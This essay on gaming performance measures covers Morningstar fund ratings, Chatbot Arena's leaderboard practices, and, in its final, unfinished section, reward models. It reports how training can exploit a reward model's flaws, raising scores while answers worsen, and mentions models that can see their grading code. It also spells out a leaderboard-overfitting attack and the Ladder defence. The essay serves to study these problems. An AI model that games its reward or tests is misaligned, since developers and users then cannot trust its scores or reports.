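Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, showed that gaming can substantially raise scores on popular measures even when trading is expensive. They then worked out what a measure would need to prevent this. As Rácz summarizes their requirements, it must give each fund a single score that depends on its percentage returns and not on its size in dollars. Departing from the benchmark must not raise the expected score of a manager with no special information, but a manager who has such information should be able to raise theirs this way. The measure must also be consistent with standard theories of how markets set prices.

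A measure meets these requirements if it has four mathematical properties:

- It rises with returns, so that real profits count.
- It is concave, meaning that each further gain adds less than the one before. A manager then can't keep raising the score by borrowing to make the same bet larger.
- It adds up separately over time, so a lucky start gives the manager no reason to change course.
- It has the form of a power function, which makes it consistent with market theory.

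The resulting measure is

$$\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\Delta t}\ln\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right)^{1-\rho}\right]$$

Here r is the fund's return, r_f the risk-free return, T the number of periods, Δt the length of each period in years, and ρ the investor's aversion to risk.

### The stars use the same measure

For monthly returns and a risk aversion of 3, the fraction in front of the logarithm is 1/(−2 × 1/12), or −6. The ratio inside the sum is one plus the excess return, ER, from Morningstar's formula. So

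$$\Theta = -6\,\ln\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+ER_t)^{-2}\right]$$

and taking the exponential of both sides gives

$$e^{\Theta} = \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+ER_t)^{-2}\right]^{-6} = 1 + MRAR(2)$$

MRAR(2) therefore equals e^Θ − 1. Because e^Θ always rises with Θ, the two measures rank any group of funds in the same order. For the steady fund in Morningstar's *MRAR Illustrated*, the average in the brackets is 0.9852, which gives a Θ of 8.9% and an MRAR of 9.4%.

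*Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) calls the two measures "very close" and notes that one states the result as a continuously compounded return and the other as an ordinary return. Maillard gives Morningstar's risk aversion as 3, which is consistent with Morningstar's own gamma of 2 because gamma is one less than the standard coefficient of risk aversion.

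The match is imperfect, however, because Morningstar uses a ρ of 3 for everything. The benchmark is the best choice for an uninformed manager only if ρ is roughly the benchmark's average excess return divided by its variance. For a stock index that beats Treasury bills by 6% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, that is 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. For a bond index with figures of 1% and 4%, it is about 6. With ρ set at 3, an unskilled manager could expect a better MRAR than the benchmark's by holding some cash in the first case and by taking extra risk in the second.

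The measure also depends on honestly reported returns. Rácz writes that smoothing can't improve it, but in Morningstar's illustration, the steadier of two funds with the same compounded return has the higher MRAR. A fund could therefore gain by reporting uneven returns as steady ones. This is harder for an ordinary stock fund, which values its holdings at market prices every day, than for a hedge fund with assets that seldom trade.

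Researchers have used the measure to look for such funds. They calculate Θ with a risk aversion of 2 and again with 3, and combine the results in a "doubt ratio":

$$DR = \frac{\Theta(2)}{\Theta(2)-\Theta(3)} + 2$$

If a fund reports good returns with almost no volatility, the two scores are nearly equal and the ratio becomes very large. Rácz reports that 34 of 1,710 hedge funds had suspiciously high ratios, and that other statistical tests flagged about 80% of those 34.

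Rare disasters get only a small extra penalty. Maillard considers a fund with a monthly volatility of 6% and returns skewed toward large losses (a skewness of −1). The skew raises the deduction for risk by about 3%, or roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. A manager of an ordinary stock fund might earn more than that by selling options, though the penalty is much larger at high volatility.

### The formula before 2002

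Morningstar's earlier formula had a more basic weakness. William Sharpe, the economist after whom the Sharpe ratio is named, analyzed it in *Morningstar's Risk-adjusted Ratings* (Sharpe, 1998). The formula started with how much more a dollar would have grown in the fund than in Treasury bills. It then subtracted a measure of risk, the average monthly shortfall against Treasury bills, with every winning month counted as zero. Morningstar divided each part by a figure for the fund's peer group, but for ranking funds within a group the formula comes down to

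$$\text{score} = \text{return} - k \times \text{average loss}$$

where k is the same for every fund in the group. Sharpe showed that this is almost exactly the score an investor would use whose satisfaction follows two straight lines, a steep one for results below Treasury bills and a shallower one for results above them. Such an investor dislikes losses, but doesn't value the tenth dollar of profit any less than the first.

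A score that changes in proportion to the size of a fund's position leads to extreme choices. If a fund puts half its money in Treasury bills, its return and average loss both halve, and so does its score. If it borrows to double its position, the score doubles. The table is for a stock fund that is expected to beat Treasury bills by 6% a year with a standard deviation of 20%, and that has 4 points deducted for losses under the old score. The other columns approximate Θ as the average excess return minus ρ/2 times the variance.

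| Share of money in the risky fund | Old formula | Θ with risk aversion 3, as in the stars | Θ with risk aversion 1.5, fitted to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 200% | 4 | −12 | 0 |

Under the old formula, this manager should take as much risk as the rules allow. If the deduction were 7 points instead of 4, every score in that column except the first would be negative, and the manager should hold only Treasury bills.

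In practice the old formula often gave unremarkable results. Morningstar normally set k from the group's own average return and average loss, so an average fund scored zero at any level of risk. *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, a longer analysis, reports a correlation of 0.986 between funds' ranks within their categories for 1994–96 and their ranks by Sharpe ratio. The two rankings could differ more after bad years, when Morningstar took k from the return on Treasury bills.

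Sharpe also objected that neither the old formula nor the Sharpe ratio is a good tool for choosing several funds to hold together. Someone with five funds cares how each moves with the other four, and a score calculated from one fund's returns alone, as MRAR also is, can't include that.

### Why a sound formula wasn't enough

MRAR is hard to game because it is concave, but awarding stars at fixed cut-offs undoes this protection. Suppose a fund is sure to finish with an MRAR of 5% and the cut-off for another star is 6%. A bet that is equally likely to add 2 points or subtract 3 lowers the fund's expected MRAR by half a point, but raises its chance of earning the star from zero to 50%.

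The option seller shows the same problem. Over a long record, with crashes at the expected rate, the fund's MRAR is about −3.2% a year, below the zero that Treasury bills would score. But in the 48% of three-year periods without a crash, it is 6.2%, which could put the fund near the top of a cautious category. The manager needs only one such period to benefit, even though the measure cannot be gamed on average over a long record.

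*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance can be gamed by managers with no skill, who can capture a sizable part of the fees intended for skilled ones. Postponing payment, taking back bonuses and fining poor performers don't solve the problem. Some performance measures, by contrast, can't be manipulated. But fund flows work like a pay scheme, because a company earns more when its rating attracts money. Even a measure that can't be manipulated therefore doesn't remove the reward for a lucky gamble.

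Other ways of gaming the ratings don't exploit the formula. When a company incubates ten funds and opens one, the record it submits is accurate and the formula is sound. Box jumping gives a fund weaker rivals without changing its MRAR. A manager who pushes up closing prices on the last day of the month changes the returns before Morningstar calculates anything.

### When hidden weights help

All of these methods are easier if the company knows the rule. The idea of hiding it dates back to at least 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which parts the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites his argument and more recent cases, including the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools. The magazine published the ranking's weights, and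 some schools cut their full-time enrollment to raise median test scores or created make-work jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signaled that it would no longer fully disclose key details.

A score is hard to protect from gaming because people with several tasks neglect those that don't count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers paid by their students' test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills on the test. When important tasks that can't be measured compete for attention with tasks that can, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A rating company has neither option, because investors decide how much a star is worth and fund companies decide who does what.

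Ederer and colleagues ask whether random weights can restore balance between two tasks when both can be measured. In a simplified version of their model, a fund company divides ten hours between research and risk control. Each hour spent on research adds 10 points to its research score, and each hour spent on risk control adds 9 points to its risk-control score. Investors need both, so their benefit is the lower of the two scores. The rater can publish a formula that averages the scores, or announce that it will toss a coin after the company has spent its hours and count only one score.

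| How the company spends its time | Average of both scores | Score under the coin toss | Benefit to investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours on research | 50 | 100 or 0 | 0 |
| Five hours on each | 47.5 | 50 or 45 | 45 |

With the published average, the company spends all its hours on research and investors get nothing. Under the coin toss, that plan could score zero. If the company dislikes risk enough to value each score at its square root, research alone is worth 5 to it and the even split is worth 6.9. Its best plan is then to spend 5.3 hours on research and 4.7 on risk control.

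Small changes to the example show when randomizing fails. A company that doesn't mind risk looks only at the averages and still spends all its time on research. If an hour of risk control adds only 2 points, even the cautious company gives it less than two hours and scores about 3. If investors want the average of the two scores and don't need both, the coin toss makes them slightly worse off by taking time away from what the company does best.

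If the rater knows that this company finds research easier, then instead of flipping a coin it can publish a slightly higher weight for risk control, so that an hour on either task earns the same. But those weights would give a company that finds risk control easier even more reason to neglect research. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published formulas of this simple weighted kind gets both companies to work on both tasks, even if each company may choose its own formula from the set.

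The proof doesn't cover more complicated formulas. In the example, the rater could publish a score equal to the average of the two square roots, which would give the cautious company the same reasons to balance its time without a lottery. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complex published scheme could beat a random one, but they think the complex scheme would be hard to describe and understand. A published formula that rewards balance is worth trying before secrecy.

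Fund ratings also fit the model poorly in one respect. Random weights deter gaming by people who dislike risk, but a manager just below a rating cut-off has a reason to take risks.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains another limit of secrecy by comparing exams with speed traps. Suppose police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine is $100 for each mile of speeding they see. If they hide, the expected fine is $10 a mile. A driver who gains $5 a mile from speeding will slow down everywhere, but one who gains $20 will speed everywhere. If the police announce where they are, the second driver will at least slow down for those 10 miles. Lazear therefore recommends telling students who find learning very difficult exactly what will be on the test. A small fund company that can't afford to improve everything might also do more if it knew which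 improvement would count.

Hiding the date on which a fund is rated may be more useful than hiding the formula's weights. If Morningstar calculated ratings as of a randomly chosen trading day each month, a manager who pushed up prices on the last day would have about a 1-in-21 chance of having picked the right one. Private test sets for AI models similarly hide the questions. But secret weights would do little about incubation, because a company that starts ten funds privately and opens only the luckiest to the public will have a good record under almost any formula.

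### Why a rater might underuse good evidence

A rater can also make gaming less worthwhile by giving less weight to whatever companies can manipulate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. In their model, each company has a true quality, η, that the rater wants to know, and a gaming ability, γ. The rater sees only a signal, x, and multiplies it by a weight, β. The more weight the signal gets, the more companies inflate it:

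$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where m is how easily the signal can be manipulated. If all companies were equally good at gaming, the rater could subtract the same amount from each and lose nothing. The trouble comes from the differences between them, because a high signal may mean either quality or a talent for gaming.

In one of their examples, quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and m is 1. A naive rater studies the signal before anyone has a reason to game it and gives it a weight of 1. Companies respond, so the rater collects new data and lowers the weight. This continues until the weight reaches 0.68, which makes the best use of the data companies produce in response to it. But a weight of 0.59 gives the most accurate ratings. The table gives the expected squared error, calculated from their formulas.

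| Weight on the signal | Error because gaming has blurred the signal | Error from giving the signal the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces gaming noticeably, and underusing the data does little harm at first. The lower weight is hard to maintain, because once companies have cut back on gaming, the signal is better and the data justify a weight of 0.74. If the rater then raises the weight, companies will expect it next time and start gaming again.

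This is a reason to publish the rule. A company that can't see the weight will guess that the rater gives the data as much weight as they justify, which brings the weight back to 0.68. A public promise to use 0.59 works only if companies can check that the rater keeps it.

Morningstar can't easily follow this advice with its stars. It gives them out in fixed proportions, so the spread of ratings stays the same however uninformative the records are. Investors could also undo a more cautious rating by looking up the returns themselves.

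An earlier paper, *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), finds that as the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would have done anyway. Showing those actions to a new audience can therefore make them less informative for the existing audience. If this applies to funds, each new investor who follows the stars makes them slightly less useful to the others.

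### What secrecy would cost

Outsiders found much of the evidence about gaming because they could read the rules. Kim needed the old and new star formulas for the placebo test, and Chen and colleagues applied Morningstar's published scores for bonds to the funds' actual holdings. If the formula were secret, a fund that lost a star because of a mistake couldn't recalculate its rating, and Morningstar could favor a customer and no one could prove it. Many of the firms Morningstar rates are also its customers, so people would suspect favoritism even if its staff behaved perfectly.

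The formula probably wouldn't stay secret, either. Stars and returns for thousands of funds are published every month, so a company with good statisticians could estimate most of the formula. Large companies would do this better than small ones, and a former Morningstar employee could help them. Secrecy could therefore widen the differences in gaming ability that make scores less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model.

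Secrecy would also weaken the incentive to cut costs that Phillips attributes to star ratings, because that incentive works only if managers know that lower costs will raise their rating. A random draw with published odds avoids some of these problems, especially if the rater reveals the result afterward so that others can check the calculation.

### Does human judgment do better?

The Medalist Rating, Morningstar's grade for a fund's prospects, relies partly on judgments that a company can't calculate in advance. Under the April 2026 method, Morningstar scores the people who run the fund, their investment process and the parent company from −2 to 2. The price score runs from 2.5 for the cheapest fund in the category to −2.5 for the most expensive. For an active fund, the total is

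$$0.70\,(0.45\,\text{People} + 0.45\,\text{Process} + 0.10\,\text{Parent}) + 0.30\,\text{Price}$$

A total above 1.2 earns Gold, above 0.8 Silver and above 0.5 Bronze. A total of −0.5 or less is Negative, and anything between that and Bronze is Neutral. Past performance is not scored separately, though analysts consider it when they judge the people and the process.

A fund that scores 1 for people, 1 for process and 0 for its parent gets 0.63 from those three scores. If 20% of the funds in its category are cheaper, its price adds 0.45, and the total of 1.08 earns Silver. To reach Gold through price alone, the company would have to cut the fee until less than 12% of the category was cheaper. The price part of the formula is published, and a company that cuts its fee to score better helps investors. A fund with the highest fee in its category gets only Bronze, even with perfect scores on everything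 else.

Caps limit what a company can gain from one strength. An active fund with average scores for both people and process can't rise above Bronze, however cheap it is. A model portfolio can't rise above Bronze in its first 18 months either, which makes it less rewarding to launch several and promote the one that gets lucky.

Ratings based on an analyst's judgment can also be gamed. A fund company can't calculate the analyst's opinion, but it can prepare its managers for the interview. Morningstar says it keeps its researchers separate from its commercial staff and normally doesn't charge companies to rate their funds. In its April 2026 method, it makes an exception for Australia and New Zealand, where it planned to start offering ratings paid for by fund companies in June. It says the fee doesn't influence the result and that it will label these ratings. But a company that can decide whether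 to buy another rating still has some leverage over the firm that sells it.

*What Should Investors Care About?* (Cheng, Lu and Zhang, 2021), a study of active US stock funds between 2011 and 2018, provides the best evidence that analysts can pick good funds. Funds that Morningstar's analysts rated Gold beat their benchmarks by 1.46% a year. Morningstar rated funds without an analyst using a machine-learning model trained to imitate the analysts' ratings, and the model's Gold funds had an advantage of 0.41%, which could have been chance.

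Much of the analysts' contribution seems to have come from choosing which funds to cover, and their grades weren't the main reason for the difference. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the model and applied it to all the funds, of which analysts covered only about 30% at the end of 2018. Among the covered funds, the model identified the good ones about as well as the analysts did, but it failed among the rest. The analysts' written reports also contributed. Even among funds with the same grade, a report tone one standard deviation more positive was followed by a style-adjusted return 0.27 percentage points a year higher.

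Few investors seem to have followed the analysts at the time. In the same study, a one-standard-deviation increase in stars raised fund flows by 17% and a similar increase in the machine rating raised them by 3%, while the analysts' rating had no detectable effect. But Cheng and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Armstrong, Genc and Verbeek that did find a link between analysts' ratings and flows. In Morningstar's own figures to 2025, funds also had larger outflows after a Medalist downgrade than after losing a star.

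If investors have begun to follow the medals, fund companies have more reason to court analysts than they did during the period that produced the ratings' good record. The April 2026 formula is also less than eight months old, so no one can yet test how well it predicts long-term returns.

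## Do public AI leaderboards draw the same responses?

AI developers respond to public rankings in some of the same ways fund companies respond to stars. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of AI chatbots, several developers have tested private versions of their models before choosing which to release. Meta also entered a version tuned to please voters. Researchers and the site's operator disagree about how much private testing raises a score. Older studies of machine-learning contests found less damage from chasing scores than many had feared.

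### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to the site run by the company Arena types a request, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena says votes cast after the models' names appear don't affect the ranking. The project began at UC Berkeley and opened to the public in May 2023. The company was called LMArena until January 2026.

A simple percentage of wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It gives each model a strength, π, and the chance that model i beats model j is

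$$P(i > j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

If model A wins three-quarters of its votes against B, it is three times as strong as B. If B wins two-thirds of its votes against C, it is twice as strong as C. A is then six times as strong as C and should win six votes in seven against it, even if voters have never compared the two. The site converts these strengths to points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

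### Testing in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. When they asked the organizers about it, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

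*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. A developer could see the results for all its variants and publish only the best, much as a fund company does when it incubates ten funds and opens one.

Singh and colleagues called this an undisclosed policy that favored a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and let any developer test as many variants as Arena's system could handle. It said large companies tested more because they built more, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January, counting image models. The reply answers the charge of secrecy fairly well, but Singh and colleagues saw no academic lab using the option, so in practice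 the advantage went to large companies.

### How much does choosing the best variant add?

Singh and colleagues first estimated the gain with a simulation, but they report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. The gain depends almost entirely on how much the variants' scores differ. By the best-of-N arithmetic, the first result implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second only 27. Arena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily, and a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, put the effect at a tenth of the size claimed.

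The researchers also ran a test on the live Arena site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organizers. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right, since two identical models with those margins would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who can withdraw the lower score benefits from this noise.

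More votes reduce the benefit. The table gives rough estimates of how far the luckiest of several identical models would score above its true level, assuming evenly matched opponents of known strength.

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
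| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Arena estimates an advantage of 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It also says the advantage disappears as new users vote. If the top-scoring of 27 variants starts with 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 new ones, its expected advantage from luck falls from 22 points to about 7. A few points can still change the order when several models are nearly tied.

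Real variants aren't identical, though. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, that had done about equally well in Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so at least part of it probably reflects a difference between the versions rather than chance.

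Arena considers this kind of selection desirable: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." Arena has a point, though it doesn't apply to funds, because a model keeps whatever qualities voters liked, while the luck behind an incubated fund's record doesn't last once the fund opens. Whether the selection helps people then depends on whether voters like the qualities that make a model useful.

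### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a high Arena score for one model, Maverick. The score came from an experimental version, different from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's organizers said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version had ranked second. TechCrunch reported that month that the downloadable version came in 32nd when the organizers tested it.

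This was like advertising one fund's record and selling investors another. The organizers published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and tightened their rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score listed before release must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model that was tested. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be tested again.

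The rule stops a developer from substituting one model for another, but developers can still tune a model for voters and then release that same model to everyone.

### Longer answers and bold type

Voters often can't check whether an answer is correct, but they can see at once whether it is long and neatly laid out. In August 2024 the group then running the site estimated how much this mattered and published a correction called style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method. The usual calculation predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models. Style control adds the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists:

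$$P(\text{A wins}) = \text{sigmoid}(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma Z)$$

Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, Z holds the differences in style, and γ measures how much each difference sways voters. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Once γ accounts for style, β should reflect the quality of the model's answers apart from style.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. If the differences are measured in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. That is an advantage of about 43 points, more than twice the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of ten identical variants. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. The coefficient for lists was higher (0.111) before the group controlled for length, because answers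 with lists tend to be longer.

The correction changed some ranks considerably:

| Model | Rank before style control | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

These shifts don't prove that anyone padded answers to win votes. A developer may simply have trained a model on what people preferred. The correction may also remove some credit for quality, since LMSYS points out that an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better. Separating the effect of length from that of quality would require an experiment that varied length at random.

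The correction also covers only the features someone has thought to measure. LMArena developed a similar adjustment for sentiment after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. Style control seems to have become the default for ordinary chat by August 2025, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records switching a new search leaderboard, where style affected votes differently, back to the uncorrected method that month.

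### Who gets the voters' questions?

Taking part in the Arena also shows developers what kinds of questions future voters are likely to ask, because a company that runs its own model receives every request sent to it. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the peak for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give users a better experience.

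The two sides nearly agree on how many contests involved open models, which anyone can download. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%, but that figure covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues attribute another 29.7% to models with public weights but more restrictive licenses, which brings their total to 38.5%.

To test how useful the Arena data are for training, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples taken from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. Another AI model judged the answers. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

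| Training examples from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objected that no human had voted in this experiment, so it couldn't show a 112% gain on the real leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the real rankings. But a test that tracks a ranking closely among existing models can stop doing so once developers train for it, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

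The flat exam scores show that the gain was narrow, but it may still be useful. Someone who asks questions like those of Arena users might well prefer the third copy. A business that wants a model to read long contracts would learn little from its improvement, since the site limited requests to 12,000 characters at the time.

### Models that disappeared

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the organizers listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 80% of proprietary models and to 88% or 89% of the more open ones. The difference is modest, but the unannounced removals made it hard for outsiders to check whether the site was following its own rules.

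Removing an AI model can affect the scores of the others. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all contests test the same thing, but the mix of users' requests changes. Requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired early will have faced few of them, and its old results still help determine its opponents' scores.

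The researchers simulated contests among four models, gradually shifting from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three. They had given the models very different strengths on the two tasks (one model beat another 90% of the time on the first and 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that removals can distort a ranking but not how often they do.

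### What Arena changed, and who pays for it

Arena adopted some of the critics' proposals. It keeps a public list of retired models, and since July 2025 it has given less weight to contests between models that appear often. In September 2025 it began to label a model's score "preliminary" if the model was first tested anonymously, until enough people have voted after its release. This goes further than its original promise, which covered only developers testing more than ten variants at once. Since November 2025 it has also shown the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold.

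Arena did not adopt the proposals that would have done most to stop selection. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score and suggested a limit of about three variants at a time. Under the policy in force in October 2026, developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. Arena also shares conversations from these tests to help developers improve their models. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a developer choose the standing instructions its public model would follow during testing. The October version no longer mentions this, so that loophole seems to have closed.

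Arena has also had to repair some of its newer scores. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, based on signs of success and failure in users' sessions. One score, for "steerability", measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit, while one that made many mistakes had many chances to earn it. Arena rewrote the score in September to count every turn it could judge.

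The site is now part of a large business. Arena launched a paid evaluation service for AI labs and other companies in September 2025. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Voting remains free. Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes by midyear.

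Like Morningstar, Arena sells services to companies it ranks. No published evidence suggests that paying raises a model's score. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation, but they can't check contests it hasn't released.

### Tests that wore out

Many AI leaderboards use a fixed set of questions instead of votes. These don't reward a pleasing style, but they become less useful for other reasons. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a time the standard test of AI coding. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

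The two faults make each other worse. If a test rejects a correct solution because it expects a detail that the problem never mentions, skill alone won't be enough to pass, but a model that has memorized the original fix can still do so. Near the top of such a leaderboard, a higher score may therefore mean that a model has memorized more of the answers. This can happen without anyone trying to game the test, since developers train models on large amounts of public text and code that may include those answers.

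### Contests that held up better than expected

Earlier evidence was more reassuring. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, shows entrants a public score based on part of the test data and picks the winners using the rest, which stays hidden until the end. Because entrants can submit many times, they could overfit, adapting to quirks of the public data that don't carry over to new data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public and hidden scores in more than 100 contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

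Researchers had been measuring image-recognition models on the same photos from ImageNet, one of the field's most heavily used benchmarks, for years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) tested those models on new photos, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models finished in nearly the same order. Models that had gained on the old photos gained at least as much on the new ones, whereas those gains should have shrunk if they had come from overfitting. The researchers concluded that the new photos were probably slightly harder.

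These older studies covered models trained on separate, well-defined data, and entrants learned about the test mostly through their scores. But a language model may have been trained on the test itself. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some families of models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. So a familiar test didn't always give misleading scores, even for language models.

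### A leaderboard that reveals less

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed in 2015 how repeated submissions could inflate a score on a public leaderboard, and how to prevent it. Suppose a contestant knows none of the answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The contestant submits 1,000 sets of random answers and reverses the answers in every set that scores below 50%. Each set is now slightly better than chance on this test. Taking the majority answer to each question combines these small advantages into a public score of about 60%, though the contestant would still score about 50% on new questions.

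The attack works because every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt propose showing a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} S_t & \text{if } S_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

S is the score of the latest submission, R the score on display and η the margin. In the example, random answers score 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With a margin of 2 points, almost all the submissions after the first would leave the displayed score unchanged, so the contestant would have nothing to combine. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed best score then stays close to the true one even after a very large number of submissions. But the margin also hides a genuine improvement of 1 point.

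The Arena could adopt a similar rule and tell developers only when a private variant had clearly beaten their previous best. This would make it harder to pick a winner by luck, but developers would still receive the voters' questions. Fresh votes after release already remove much of that luck. The Ladder is better suited to a fixed test with hidden answers, though it can't help once those answers have entered a model's training data.

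## What happens when a public reward model is the training target?

Training a language model to raise a reward model's score usually improves its answers at first, but with more training the answers can get worse while the score keeps rising. This can happen even if the reward model is private, because training uses its scores either way. Researchers have measured the effect repeatedly since 2022, but there is very little evidence on whether publishing a reward model makes the effect worse.

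### How reward models learn, and how developers use them

A reward model scores another model's outputs so that the other model can be trained to score higher. It learns from pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or another AI model has marked the better one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and predicts the chance that answer A beats answer B using the Bradley-Terry formula behind Arena's ranking, with e^r as each answer's strength. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that A wins is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as likely as possible under this formula. It can then score answers nobody has judged.

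Developers use these scores in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The model itself stays the same. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to update the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has the model write responses, rates them, and updates the model to give high-rated responses more often and low-rated ones less often.

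Either the selection rule or the training process can exploit a flaw in the score without anyone intending it to.

### What it means for a reward model to be "seen"

A fund manager sees Morningstar's formula by reading it. A reward model can be visible in several ways:

- Training receives the scores. This is true of every reward model, public or secret. The process doesn't need to read the reward model, since trying many answers and reinforcing the ones that score well will also find its mistakes.
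- Developers can study a released model. They can score as many answers as they like, learn what it overrates, and choose training data to suit it. They can also find its flaws and warn other people.
- The language model may know how its work is scored. It may have read about reward models in its training data, or it may have the grading code or a running score in front of it while it works.

### Measuring the rise and fall

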